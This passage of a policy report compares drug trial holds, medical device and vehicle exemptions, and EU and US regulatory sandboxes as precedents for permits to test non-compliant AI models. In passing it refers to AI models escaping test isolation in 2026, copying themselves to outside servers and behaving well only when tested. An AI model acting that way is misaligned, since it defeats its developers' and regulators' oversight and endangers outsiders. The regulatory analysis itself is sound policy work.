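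To lift a hold, the sponsor corrects the fault and sends a complete response, which the FDA must answer within 30 days. This time silence does not count as permission, so the sponsor may not resume until the FDA allows it. The sponsor can ask for reconsideration. If every study under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive. The FDA can also terminate an application, normally after giving the sponsor 30 days to reply, or at once if the danger is immediate and substantial.

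Few new applications are put on hold. In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 and placed 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. More than half of those became active within a year. Reviewers most often cited problems with how the company made the drug or controlled its quality, ahead of problems with the trial or the animal data. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* links to a report that the centre issued 380 holds in fiscal 2022, its highest total in 12 years. That figure includes all holds, so it doesn't show whether a new application had become more likely to be put on hold.

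A low rate of holds could mean that the FDA is lenient or that sponsors are careful. Mikhail's account of companies sending too much data suggests that the rate is low largely because sponsors work to avoid a hold, though the extra work causes some delay. An AI office might issue more holds at first, because neither the office nor applicants would know what a good application looks like.

Most of the grounds for a hold would need little change for AI. An office could stop a test because the testers were unqualified or had not described the isolation in enough detail. The main ground would have to cover risk to anyone, since the drug version mentions only risk to subjects. A hold would also be less reliable than it is for drugs, which patients stop taking when doctors stop supplying them. A model that has already copied itself to someone else's server may keep running after the developer has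 obeyed the order.

### How the device rules sort studies by risk

The medical device rules, *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980), Part 812 in the Code of Federal Regulations, are in one respect a closer precedent. The exemption covers devices that would otherwise have to meet a performance standard, and can even cover a device that the FDA has banned. The rules therefore provide a lawful way to test on people a device known to fail a standard, and such a device is much like a non-compliant AI system.

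Part 812 also divides studies by risk. A device counts as a significant risk if it could seriously harm a subject's health, safety or welfare. The definition mentions implants and life-supporting devices. The sponsor of a significant-risk study applies to the FDA under the 30-day rule. The FDA can refuse if it has reason to believe the risks to subjects outweigh the expected benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge gained.

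For other devices, the sponsor explains to an ethics board why the risk is not significant. If the board agrees and approves the study, the law treats the study as having an approved FDA application. The sponsor still has to obtain consent, monitor the study and keep records. If the board finds that the risk is significant, the sponsor must tell the FDA within five working days, according to the University of Arizona's *Abbreviated IDE Requirements* (2021). The FDA can also require a full application.

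This would suit a developer that runs 2,000 tests a year. The regulator could read the 40 most dangerous plans while a board looked at perhaps 200 others, and the rest could go ahead without review. The weakness is that the sponsor makes the first judgement of risk. OpenAI could plausibly have called its cyber test low-risk because the environment was isolated, and a board without security experts might have agreed. For AI, the law should name some tests that always go to the regulator, including any test of a highly capable model with reduced safeguards in an environment that no independent party has checked.

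### Carpenter and Ezell's objections

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether FDA-style approval would work for frontier models. They argued that approval regulation works for drugs because regulators know what the product is and who makes it, can measure the main risks, and can see that a test is taking place. They concluded that these conditions might not yet exist for AI, but stressed that they had not shown such regulation to be impossible. Much of their argument concerns approval for development or release, so parts of it are weaker objections to a permit for a single test.

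A frontier model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. A drug is a particular molecule, but a model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new software, and it is unclear how much change makes it a new product. Regulators also learn about a drug by pooling the experience of thousands of patients who took it, and evidence about a model is harder to pool when every company runs a slightly different version.

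The problem is smaller for a test permit, because the permit can name one file of weights, the tools connected to it and the dates of the test. Drug trials don't require a finished product either. Under Part 312, the FDA accepts that the drug's preparation and dosage form will probably change during the investigation, and expects final specifications only at the end. It is still difficult to decide whether results from one version hold for another made a few days later. A rule for amendments can specify when to repeat a test, but someone has to work out which changes matter.

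**The harms from AI are deeply uncertain.** Carpenter and Ezell borrow from economics the distinction between not knowing the probabilities of possible events and not knowing what all the possible events are. Testers are likely to look only for failures they have already imagined. Before 2008, for example, no bank stress test included a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also have learned during training to behave well when it is tested.

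Drug law partly addresses this objection by limiting the dose and the number of people in Phase 1, since nobody knows all the side effects of a new drug before the first human takes it. Regulators can also put a trial on hold solely because they lack information. But these limits work because the harm from a drug usually grows with the number of people who take it. A contained AI test relies on isolation to limit harm, and if the isolation fails, the harm may have no obvious upper limit. The escapes of 2026 strengthen the objection, but they also gave regulators a specific failure to test for, which fits Carpenter and Ezell's suggestion that regulators collect measurable risks as they come to light.

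**The risk can spread.** A failed AI model may still be worth stealing, whereas a failed drug usually stays on the shelf and few people would want to steal it. Some medical products also carry risks that spread, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that infectious disease specialists know many of the warning signs. They also worry that developers will move to countries with weaker rules. The history they recount is somewhat reassuring, because Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States and later tightened them. But that took decades, and a developer can rent computers abroad within a day.

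**A regulator may not see the test.** Drug trials are hard to hide because they need hospitals, patients and supplies of the drug. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a regulator could detect the training of a large model from the amount of computing it uses. This would help much less with tests, which usually need far less computing. Even drug companies neglect some of the studies they owe. A study that Carpenter and Ezell cite found that, five years after a group of drugs was approved in 2008, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research.

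The SAFE AI Act would address this problem by stationing government evaluators inside the companies. Carpenter and Ezell also write that drug companies behave well in front of the FDA because their future profits depend on approvals they haven't yet received. Frontier developers release new models often, so the same incentive could work for them if release also required approval. Without that requirement, a developer has less to lose by hiding a test.

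### How Certified Safe responds

*Certified Safe*, the 2024 plan for approval regulation, is more optimistic about frontier AI. It argues that developers follow a fairly standard process, and that the cost of training keeps the number of dangerous models small. The plan is based mainly on aircraft certification. An AI developer would have to estimate before training how the model's abilities would grow, and have its security checked. A model that passed would receive a "deployment card" stating where and how the developer could use it.

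This approach deals fairly well with defining the product, because the regulator writes the requirements for each model. It also deals with theft earlier than a release rule would, because the security checks come before the model exists. It does less about uncertainty. The plan lists among its main challenges how to write a complete set of requirements and how to design experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. It also says that a threshold based on computing may be a poor way to separate safe models from dangerous ones.

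Some of the disagreement is about timing. Carpenter and Ezell note that American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from the market but not block new ones, and manufacturers did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn from lighter AI rules what stricter ones should contain, and the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois could now help in this way. But they concede that learning from experience is a poor plan for harms so severe that society could not easily recover from them.

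### People who never agreed to the test

The most obvious difference between a drug trial and an AI test is consent. A volunteer in a Phase 1 trial has been told the risks and agreed to take them, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to anything. Even in an outside trial, a bank that accepts the risk to its own network can't consent for its customers.

One reply is that contained tests are more like chemical plants than drug trials. A plant is not supposed to affect its neighbours, and its owner doesn't ask each of them to sign a consent form. The law controls the risk with safety rules and makes the owner pay for accidents. The comparison is fair when the developer has good evidence that the isolation works.

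Where that evidence is missing, the rule for emergency drug research is the better precedent. When patients cannot consent, the sponsor has to file separately and wait for written permission, however long the FDA takes to respond. A developer that wants to run a highly capable model with reduced safeguards in an unproven environment should also have to wait for written permission, because it too is asking to put people at risk without their consent.

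## Exemption from named standards: how non-compliant vehicles reach the road

A car maker in the United States can launch a new model without government approval, whereas a drug company must wait for the FDA to approve its product. The maker itself certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which are numbered rules on things such as brakes, lamps and mirrors. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes the standards, uses official tests for its own checks, but the maker doesn't have to run them before certifying. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) confirms that a maker may base its certification on computer simulation or engineering judgement.

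A maker needs permission only for a vehicle that fails a standard. The U.S. Code forbids manufacturing such a vehicle for sale, selling it, importing it or introducing it into interstate commerce. The last ban keeps it off public roads even for a test. Vehicle law therefore has the same circular problem as a ban on operating non-compliant AI.

### Three ways out of the ban

The simplest route is the testing exception in section 30112(b)(10), which Congress added in December 2015. It covers vehicles that a manufacturer puts on the road solely for testing or evaluation and agrees not to sell afterwards. *49 U.S.C. § 30112* also requires the manufacturer to have distributed certified vehicles in the United States, and given the government its identification details, before the exception became law. The manufacturer doesn't have to file a test plan or show that the vehicle is safe.

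The cut-off date excludes every newer company, no matter how careful it is. Nuro, a start-up that makes driverless delivery vehicles, could not use the exception because it only became a manufacturer in 2018. A similar clause for AI would let today's developers test freely and make later entrants apply. A record of compliance is some evidence of competence, but a company can also earn one after the law passes.

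The temporary exemption, under section 30113 and Part 555 of the federal transport rules, goes further and allows commercial use. NHTSA must find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law. The applicant must also qualify on one of four grounds, which NHTSA calls bases:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a small maker that has tried in good faith to comply.
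- The exemption would help a maker develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as protective as the standard.
- The exemption would help a maker develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle, and would not "unreasonably lower" its safety.
- Compliance would prevent the maker from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as vehicles that comply. NHTSA calls this basis equivalent overall safety.

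Finally, section 30114 allows exemptions for research and demonstrations, among other purposes, on terms the government sets. Until 2025, NHTSA granted these exemptions to automated vehicles only if they were imported, under the rules in Part 591. The exemption does not cover commercial service, and in 2018 NHTSA ordered an operator in Florida to stop taking children to school in an imported test shuttle.

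| Route | Who qualifies | What the company must show | Sale or commercial use | Cap | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing exception, § 30112(b)(10) | Makers that distributed certified vehicles in the US before December 2015 | That the purpose is solely testing or evaluation | No sale, even after the test | None | No fixed limit |
| Temporary exemption for hardship, § 30113 | Makers of no more than 10,000 vehicles in the past year | Hardship, a good-faith attempt to comply, and public interest | Allowed | No annual cap on exempted vehicles | Up to three years of production |
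| Temporary exemption on the other three bases, § 30113 | Any maker | The safety finding for that basis, and public interest | Allowed, subject to NHTSA's terms | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months | Up to two years of production |
| Research and demonstration, § 30114 | Importers; since 2025, American makers too | A research, demonstration or similar purpose | No commercial service | NHTSA's terms | NHTSA's terms |

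Under Part 555, NHTSA publishes the application, invites comments and then publishes its reasons for granting or refusing the exemption. The process has no equivalent of the FDA's 30-day rule. Nuro applied in October 2018 and got its answer in February 2020, nearly 16 months later, which is enough time for an AI developer to train several new models.

### How NHTSA judges equal safety

NHTSA treated "equivalent overall safety" as a comparison, not as a requirement to prove that a vehicle is safe. It compared two hypothetical, nearly identical versions of Nuro's vehicle, the R2X, one with the required equipment and one without. Nuro met the test if the version without it was no less safe. Nuro had already used a similar vehicle with the required equipment to deliver groceries in Scottsdale, Arizona, so that version was not entirely hypothetical.

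No federal standard covered how well driving software performed, so Nuro could lawfully have put the same software in a fully compliant R2X. Both versions would have driven the same way, so NHTSA could compare them without deciding whether either drove well.

The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, objected that the standards often assume a human driver without saying so. A mirror prevents a crash only if someone looks in it and reacts. On this view, a company that wants to omit mirrors should have to show that its software responds to what is behind the vehicle as a person would. NHTSA answered that the law requires it to judge relative safety, not whether the vehicle passes an absolute threshold. It left open whether it would consider the software for a vehicle that needed many more exemptions.

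NHTSA's reading fits the words of the statute, but the objection is serious because the reading leaves the largest danger out of the safety finding. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a developer asks for an exemption from a rule that a model must label its output as machine-made. If the regulator compares the model with a version that adds the labels, it will not consider the model's ability to break into computers, because both versions are equally good at it. A drafter who borrows this test should also let the regulator examine dangers that the two versions share.

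### Nuro's three waivers

The R2X was an electric vehicle with a top speed of 25 miles per hour, no seats and no manual controls, and it carried only goods. As a low-speed vehicle, it had to meet only one standard, number 500. Nuro asked for an exemption from three of that standard's requirements.

The standard requires mirrors so that a driver can see behind the vehicle, but the R2X's software used cameras and other sensors. NHTSA added that protruding mirrors might injure pedestrians. The windshield rule requires glass that helps keep people inside the vehicle in a crash and gives the driver a clear view, but the R2X had neither driver nor passengers. The third rule limits how long the rear camera image may stay on after the vehicle stops reversing, because it could distract a driver. Software doesn't get distracted this way, and a continuous rear view might help it.

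Nuro also argued that leaving out the windshield made room for a softer front end that would crumple if it hit a pedestrian. Nuro supplied no data on how well this worked, so NHTSA gave the feature no weight. Nuro still qualified for the exemption because the rules served no purpose in its vehicle, and it did not have to prove that anything it had added was safer.

Nuro also needed relief from parts of the official test for rear cameras, which call for a full fuel tank and a driver's seat in a set position. NHTSA agreed to a full battery and a remote operator's seat instead. The camera still had to meet the performance requirements. AI rules may well need to allow this kind of waiver, for instance if the prescribed test uses a chat window and the model runs only inside a coding tool.

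Nuro did not need one of the exemptions it had asked for. It thought a rule required the rear camera to switch off when the vehicle left reverse, but NHTSA explained that the rule only prevented the camera from switching off before then. Such mistakes are easier to catch when the applicant has to name each rule.

The exemption ran from February 2020 to February 2022 and came with conditions. Nuro had to keep ownership and control of the vehicles for their whole life, obtain any state and local approvals it needed, and be able to stop the entire fleet remotely. It had to report crashes promptly and, every 90 days, report the miles driven, changes to the driving software, and any breaches of traffic law. After a cybersecurity incident that could affect safety, it had to halt every R2X and wait for NHTSA's approval to resume.

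Many of these conditions concerned the driving software, which played no part in the safety finding. NHTSA could impose them because the law lets it attach any terms it considers appropriate. The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade group, wanted any reports to cover only the waived features and to end after two years. NHTSA was right to reject both limits, because faulty software was much more likely to kill someone than a missing mirror, and an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

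### The cap of 2,500 vehicles

On three of the four bases for exemption, a company may produce up to 2,500 exempted vehicles in any 12 months, so Nuro could have built 5,000 over two years. The time limit also applies to production, so a vehicle built on the last day may stay in service for years under the same conditions. According to NHTSA's 2026 *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, the cap covers vehicles that a company leases or operates commercially as well as those it sells, so a robotaxi company can't avoid it by keeping its vehicles.

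The cap allows a sizeable business, but it makes rare harms hard to measure. Suppose a company puts 2,500 vehicles on the road on the first day and another 2,500 a year later, and each drives 100 miles a day. The fleet would cover about 274 million miles in two years. If human drivers on the same streets cause one death per 100 million miles, they would cause two or three over that distance. Even if the fleet caused none, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.1 per 100 million miles, by the same rule of thumb that applies to side effects in drug trials. A company that built up its fleet gradually would drive fewer miles in those two years, so its true rate would be even less certain.

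A cap works best against faults that cause harm one vehicle at a time, such as a badly placed mirror. A faulty update to driving software can reach every vehicle on the same night, so the ability to stop the whole fleet helps more than the cap does. Copies of an AI model also share their faults, and they are harder to count than vehicles because a developer can exceed a cap of 2,500 in minutes, without a factory.

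The cap makes it hard for a company to rely on exemptions permanently. A company that wants to build 50,000 vehicles a year has to comply or persuade NHTSA to change the standard. Applicants on these three bases must also state at the outset whether they intend to comply when the exemption ends. Regulators could require the same statement from applicants for an AI permit.

### Zoox and the 2025 change

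Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, first tried to do without an exemption. It announced in July 2022 that it had certified its custom-built vehicle as compliant, although the standards set requirements for features such as steering wheels and pedals. Korosec (2025) reported in *Federal regulators give Zoox an exemption for its custom-built robotaxis* that NHTSA disagreed and opened an investigation in March 2023. In August 2025 the agency closed the investigation and gave Zoox an exemption to demonstrate the vehicle on public roads.

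According to *NHTSA grants exemption to Zoox's self-driving vehicles* (Gullapalli, 2025), NHTSA had just opened its research and demonstration exemption to American-built automated vehicles, and Zoox's was the first to use it. Until then, a company could get this exemption for an automated vehicle built abroad but not for the same vehicle built in the United States, a distinction that was hard to justify on safety grounds.

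The three-year dispute also exposed a weakness of self-certification. When it is unclear how a rule applies to a new kind of product, the company can decide in its own favour and start work. An AI law that lets developers declare their own compliance will have the same problem. A quick way to get a binding ruling would probably cost both sides less than an investigation.

The demonstration exemption didn't allow commercial service, so Zoox also applied under Part 555. NHTSA (2026) granted the application on the basis of equivalent overall safety. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers certain requirements in eight standards, including those for wipers, lamps, brakes and occupant crash protection. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year but can't sell any to the public.

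Zoox had a harder case to make than Nuro because its vehicle carries passengers and can reach 75 miles per hour, so it couldn't argue that there was nobody inside to protect. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the vehicle's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving software would operate appropriately (Roy (2026), in *Exclusive-Amazon's Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*). As with Nuro, NHTSA addressed that doubt by attaching conditions. It required extra reports, for example when a vehicle stops inappropriately on the road.

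### Changes to the rules in 2026

The Zoox grant uses a new mechanism that NHTSA calls an operational authorization. The exemption specifies which standards the vehicles need not meet, and a separate authorization sets the conditions for operating the vehicles. Zoox can start under a cautious first authorization and later ask to add places or capabilities. Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation* describes the scheme as letting NHTSA widen operations in steps as the technology matures.

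For an AI developer, the updates would work much like amendments to a drug trial's filing, with the same risk of drift. Outsiders would also have little say in them. The public can comment on the original application, but NHTSA promises in its guidance only to publish later authorizations as it issues them.

*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, a July 2026 press release from NHTSA, also announced an interim rule that would let the agency's Administrator extend exemptions to vehicles that already exist. Previously, exemptions covered only vehicles built after the grant. An AI permit would have to cover existing models from the start, since a developer usually learns which requirements a model fails only after training it. But regulators may find it harder to refuse a permit once a company has spent its money.

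NHTSA is also rewriting the standards. It has proposed changes to the rules on gear shifting, windshield wiping, tyre placards and brakes, and plans to revise others, including those for mirrors and lamps. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* reported that one proposal would drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may become unnecessary once the revisions are complete. It makes sense to revise rules that don't fit driverless vehicles, because granting every such vehicle the same waiver every two years would be wasteful.

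These revisions remove requirements written for human drivers, but they add no tests for the software that replaces the driver. NHTSA is paying for a three-year, $5 million project to help create the first performance standards for automated vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) also reported work on requirements for how such vehicles behave on the road. If NHTSA adopts such standards, a compliant version of a driverless vehicle would have to drive acceptably, and the equal-safety comparison would include the software.

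Only Congress can raise the cap of 2,500, because it is set by statute. The SELF DRIVE Act, the main House bill on automated vehicles, would set safety standards, override state laws on these vehicles and let companies build them without manual controls, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A substitute text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (Bilirakis, 2026), also has a section on testing and evaluation, which the 2015 exception covers.

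A House subcommittee advanced the SELF DRIVE Act in February by 12 votes to 11, while the full committee approved a broader Motor Vehicle Modernization Act by 48 to 1, according to the tracker Congress Docket. In January, Brooks (2026) testified for the Center for Auto Safety that a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would allow commercial deployment without notice to the public or even minimal federal safety evaluation. If that reading is right, the act would give up the main strength of Part 555, the requirement that a company publicly explain its failures before the vehicles enter service.

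### Applying the method to an AI model

Under NHTSA's guidance, an applicant identifies each standard that the vehicle fails, describes how the vehicle departs from it and gives evidence for the chosen basis for exemption. If the software-writing model failed three requirements in a future law, its developer could do the same for each one.

The first requirement is an on-screen notice telling users they are dealing with a machine. A bank runs the model inside an automated system where nobody sees a screen, so the notice has no purpose, much like a mirror on the R2X. A regulator could waive this requirement with little risk.

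The second requirement is that a person approve every change the model makes to a program. The developer proposes that the model work on a copy and that engineers review all the changes together before the bank uses them. This might be as safe as the required method, or safer if reviewers who must approve 300 changes a day get tired and stop checking them. The developer would need trial data to show this. Without it, the regulator should give the claim no more weight than NHTSA gave Nuro's claim about its crumpling front end.

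The third requirement is that the model refuse to help with break-ins, but it still helps with one such request in ten. This rule fits the product, and the model does what the rule is meant to prevent. A compliant version would refuse all these requests, so the faulty version can't be as safe in the same use.

The developer might reply that isolation makes up for the missing refusals. Whether it does depends on what the faulty model is compared with. A faulty model on sealed computers may well be safer than a compliant model that anyone can use, but it is more dangerous than a compliant model on the same sealed computers. NHTSA compared Nuro's two versions in the same use, and the faulty model would fail that comparison. A drafter who prefers to compare it with a compliant model open to anyone has to write that into the law, and the regulator would then have to judge how well the faulty model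 is isolated.

The method also needs rules specific enough to waive one at a time. Nuro could request an exemption from a numbered paragraph about mirrors. An AI developer can't do that with the EU's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, because failing that duty means failing at safety in general. Such exemptions will become more useful if AI laws start to include detailed technical requirements, which are also the ones most likely to go out of date.

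For the third failure, the exemption basis for low-emission vehicles is a better model than the basis that requires equal safety. It accepts some loss of safety if the loss is not unreasonable and the exemption helps the company develop or evaluate the vehicle. In the Nuro case, NHTSA suggested that a more innovative technology might justify a larger loss, while familiar battery technology could justify little or none. By analogy, a test that might explain a new kind of failure could justify some risk, while repeating a known test for the fiftieth time could justify almost none.

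NHTSA never had to apply that reasoning to Nuro, because it found no loss of safety. The case gives a drafter useful wording but no example of how much risk is too much. The R2X was also light and slow, which limited the damage any one vehicle could do. The damage from an AI model that escapes from a test has no such limit, so a developer that wants to test an unsafe model should have to justify the risk of the test itself, as a drug company does.

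## Supervised trials in regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, officials agree on a trial plan with the company and advise it while the trial runs. A vehicle exemption, by contrast, waives named rules and leaves the company to run the vehicle mostly on its own. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) traces the sandbox idea to Sir Mark Walport, the British government's chief scientific adviser, who based it on clinical trials of medicines. In 2016, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial firms, adopted the idea for fintech (new financial products built on digital technology). By 2024, about 70% of EU countries had a fintech sandbox.

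### Two kinds of scheme with one name

Some sandboxes relax a rule during the trial. In 2004, the central bank of the Philippines temporarily relaxed its rules so that two telecoms companies could test payments by mobile phone. It supervised the trial closely and issued formal guidelines five years later.

Other sandboxes leave every rule in force and offer only advice. France's data protection authority runs one for projects that use personal data. It calls the scheme a "sandbox" rather than a "regulatory sandbox" because it does not exempt participants from the law.

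*Testing the Future of AI*, a review of American schemes by the law firm Manatt, distinguishes sandboxes, which test AI in a controlled environment, from "regulatory relief" programmes, which suspend selected rules while a company tests its product in the real world. It notes that some state and federal legislation calls the second kind "sandboxes" too. A drafter therefore has to look at the powers in each scheme rather than its title.

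If the law bans operating a non-compliant system, official advice can't make a test lawful. Advice is enough only where the rules apply from release onward, as they mostly do in the EU's AI Act. If another country copied the EU's sandbox into a law that banned operation, its officials would be advising companies on illegal tests unless the country added a clause lifting the ban for any test that follows the agreed plan.

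### What the EU's sandboxes offer

Article 57 of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter VI*, requires every member state to have at least one national sandbox, alone or shared with other countries. Joining is voluntary, but a company that joins must agree a sandbox plan with the authority, covering the aims, methods, conditions and timetable of the work. The Act does not limit how long the work can last. A World Bank survey of 73 fintech sandboxes found that tests ran from three months to two years, and that more than two-thirds lasted at least a year.

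Suppose a company is developing a tool that ranks job applicants. Officials in the sandbox explain what the Act requires of such a tool and help the company look for risks. They notice that the tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men, so the company retrains it and tests it again. If the company can't fix the fault, the authority can permanently stop the test.

At the end of a sandbox trial, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and learned. The company can use the report as evidence that its system complies, and the bodies that check compliance must take it "positively into account". But as Ahern points out, completing a sandbox does not create a presumption that the system complies. A company can get that presumption by following official technical standards, and may prefer to. The FDA's agreements with drug companies on the design of late-stage trials give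 more certainty than an exit report does.

The developer stays liable for any damage that the experiment does to third parties, even if officials agreed to every step. This may discourage developers from joining a sandbox, as some legal scholars object, but the alternative is worse because victims would have to pay for a test they had no part in. It is less clear whether a developer that followed its plan has taken reasonable care. If a court decided that it had, a victim who had to prove fault could lose. A law on test permits could avoid this problem by making the developer pay whether or not it was at fault.

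The Act also bars the authorities from fining a company for breaching it if the company keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The same protection applies to other laws if the authorities responsible for those laws helped supervise the system and gave guidance.

This protection from fines is weaker than it seems. Most of the AI Act's duties begin when a system reaches the market or goes into service, so participants have few duties to breach while they are still in the sandbox. The protection matters more under data protection law, which applies as soon as a company puts personal data into a system under development. But the Act states that it does not affect the powers of data protection authorities, so its ability to stop them from imposing fines is doubtful.

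Article 59 relaxes a rule by letting participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if the system serves an important public interest such as health or energy and other kinds of data would not suffice. The processing may not lead to decisions affecting the people the data describe, a condition that WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) calls particularly challenging. For example, a hospital could test a diagnostic system on old records, but couldn't change those patients' treatment based on the results.

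The EU's sandboxes mainly provide guidance. They would suit a company that is unsure how the Act applies to its product, but they offer much less to one that knows its system fails a requirement and wants to test it on the public.

### Real-world tests under Articles 60 and 61

The Act has a separate route for that second company. *Article 60*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says a company may test a high-risk system in real conditions without joining a sandbox. The Act classes systems as high-risk if they could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as tools for hiring or university admissions.

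A test that meets all the conditions does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. The company can therefore test the system on real people before the conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. This makes Article 60 much closer to a test permit than Article 57 is.

The company first files a testing plan with the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, much as an American drug trial may start if the FDA does not object. In countries whose law does not recognise tacit approval, the company must wait for a decision. A company that filed the same plan in two countries on 1 March could start in one on 31 March and still be waiting in the other in June. Ahern fears that companies will choose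 the most convenient national sandbox, and the difference in approval rules gives them a similar reason to choose one country over another for testing.

The test may last only as long as necessary, and at most six months. The company can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. The text does not require a second approval, so the authority has to act on its own initiative if it thinks the test has become a way to keep the system in use.

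People who take part must give informed consent under Article 61. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The police may test a system without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

The company must also make sure that people can reverse or disregard what the system predicts, recommends or decides. With the hiring tool, a manager can ignore its ranking and read the applications again. The condition is harder to meet for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, if the agent can send money or delete files. A bank can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back a customer list once the agent has published it. Applied strictly, the condition would limit such tests to copies of real systems, or to agents that wait for a person to confirm each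 irreversible action.

Qualified staff must oversee the test, and the company must register it in an EU database. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. If a serious incident occurs, the company has to report it and reduce the danger at once, or else suspend or end the test. It also needs a procedure for recalling the system quickly, and it is liable for damage.

These conditions are sensible for a product that affects its users. They protect outsiders such as Hugging Face less, because the consent rule covers only test participants and liability helps only after the damage has happened.

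Article 60 does not lift the Act's outright bans on certain uses of AI, but even a ban may need an exception for testing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, prohibits AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, including general-purpose systems whose makers have not taken adequate measures to prevent it. To find out whether its measures work, a developer has to try to get past them, and an attempt that succeeds produces illegal material. A recital therefore states that the ban should not prevent legitimate testing for compliance where national law provides a defence for it. This addresses the circular problem directly, but the exception is fragile because the defence depends on each country's law.

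### Whether a frontier model could qualify

Both routes cover AI *systems*, so a frontier model does not qualify by itself. The developer would first have to build it into something people can use, such as a coding tool. This is a small obstacle to entering a sandbox. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that Article 57 does not limit sandboxes to high-risk systems, so a coding tool could take part.

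Which sandbox can admit an AI system appears to depend on who made the general-purpose model inside it. Under the amendments that the European Union adopted in July, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises a system when the same company or group made both the system and the model, with exceptions such as critical infrastructure. The amendments also describe national sandboxes as covering the systems that member states supervise. If this means they cover only those systems, a start-up that builds a coding tool on OpenAI's model can apply to a national sandbox, but OpenAI can't do so with its own tool. OpenAI would need an EU-level sandbox run by the AI Office, where smaller companies would have priority.

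Article 60 covers fewer systems. It applies to the uses on the Act's high-risk list and, since July 2026, to AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets member states set up similar tests for vehicles and aircraft. Neither article covers the software-writing model that a dozen banks try in June, unless the banks use it for a listed purpose such as sorting job applicants.

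The Act's exclusion for testing does not cover the banks' trial, because the trial takes place in real conditions. Article 60 does not cover it either, and the Act does not address real-world testing outside a sandbox for systems that are not high-risk. A cautious lawyer would assume that supplying the tool to the banks puts it on the market. Offering it free or calling it a "beta" would not change this, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains, because the Act's definitions also cover free supply.

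This matters little for an ordinary coding tool, since few of the Act's duties apply to systems that aren't high-risk. It matters more for a frontier developer, because placing the model on the market also triggers the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. If the developer doesn't meet that duty, it has no clear lawful way to hold an outside trial in the EU unless a sandbox admits the model. The circular problem therefore arises here too, although the Act otherwise leaves testing fairly free.

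When the European Commission proposed the 2026 amendments in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), it promised to prioritize guidance on the exclusions for research and testing. That guidance could remove some of the doubt by stating when a limited trial with a few business customers counts as placing a system on the market.

### Deadlines after the 2026 amendments

The amendments gave member states an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to open their national sandboxes. But the real-world testing route has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The main requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

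A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day gives companies only four months before the first set of high-risk rules applies. A company that joins that day and tests for a year, as most participants in the fintech sandboxes did, will finish eight months after those rules take effect. Until December 2027, the maker of a hiring tool has little reason to request a real-world test under Article 60, because it can sell the tool without meeting the high-risk requirements. There will probably be little evidence until then of how well Article 60 works.

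The EU-level sandbox is even less certain. The European Commission planned for the AI Office to set one up from 2028, but under the final law the Office "may" do so, with no date set. The Commission estimated that its new tasks under the proposal would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them moved from other work. Most of these tasks concern supervision, so the Commission would have to divide those staff between the sandbox, inspections and investigations.

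### Schemes that relax the rules

American states have gone further in suspending rules. In Utah, a company signs an agreement with the state's AI policy office and the agency whose rules obstruct it, and the agency then does not enforce those rules against the company. By early 2026, Utah had made three such agreements in health care, according to Manatt.

In one trial, Utah lets a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The state considered this a good first case because renewals carry fairly low clinical risk, take up a lot of clinicians' time, and help patients keep taking their medicine. It is introducing the tool in phases, with interim reports. It is also interested in trials of AI that helps with diagnosis or starts new prescriptions.

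Starting with renewals is a sound choice, since a clinician has already decided that the patient needs the drug. Renewals still carry risk, because a patient's kidney function may have declined since the last prescription, making a previously safe dose too high. The trial will reveal such mistakes only if someone checks the patients afterwards, since a count of completed renewals would show only that the tool is convenient.

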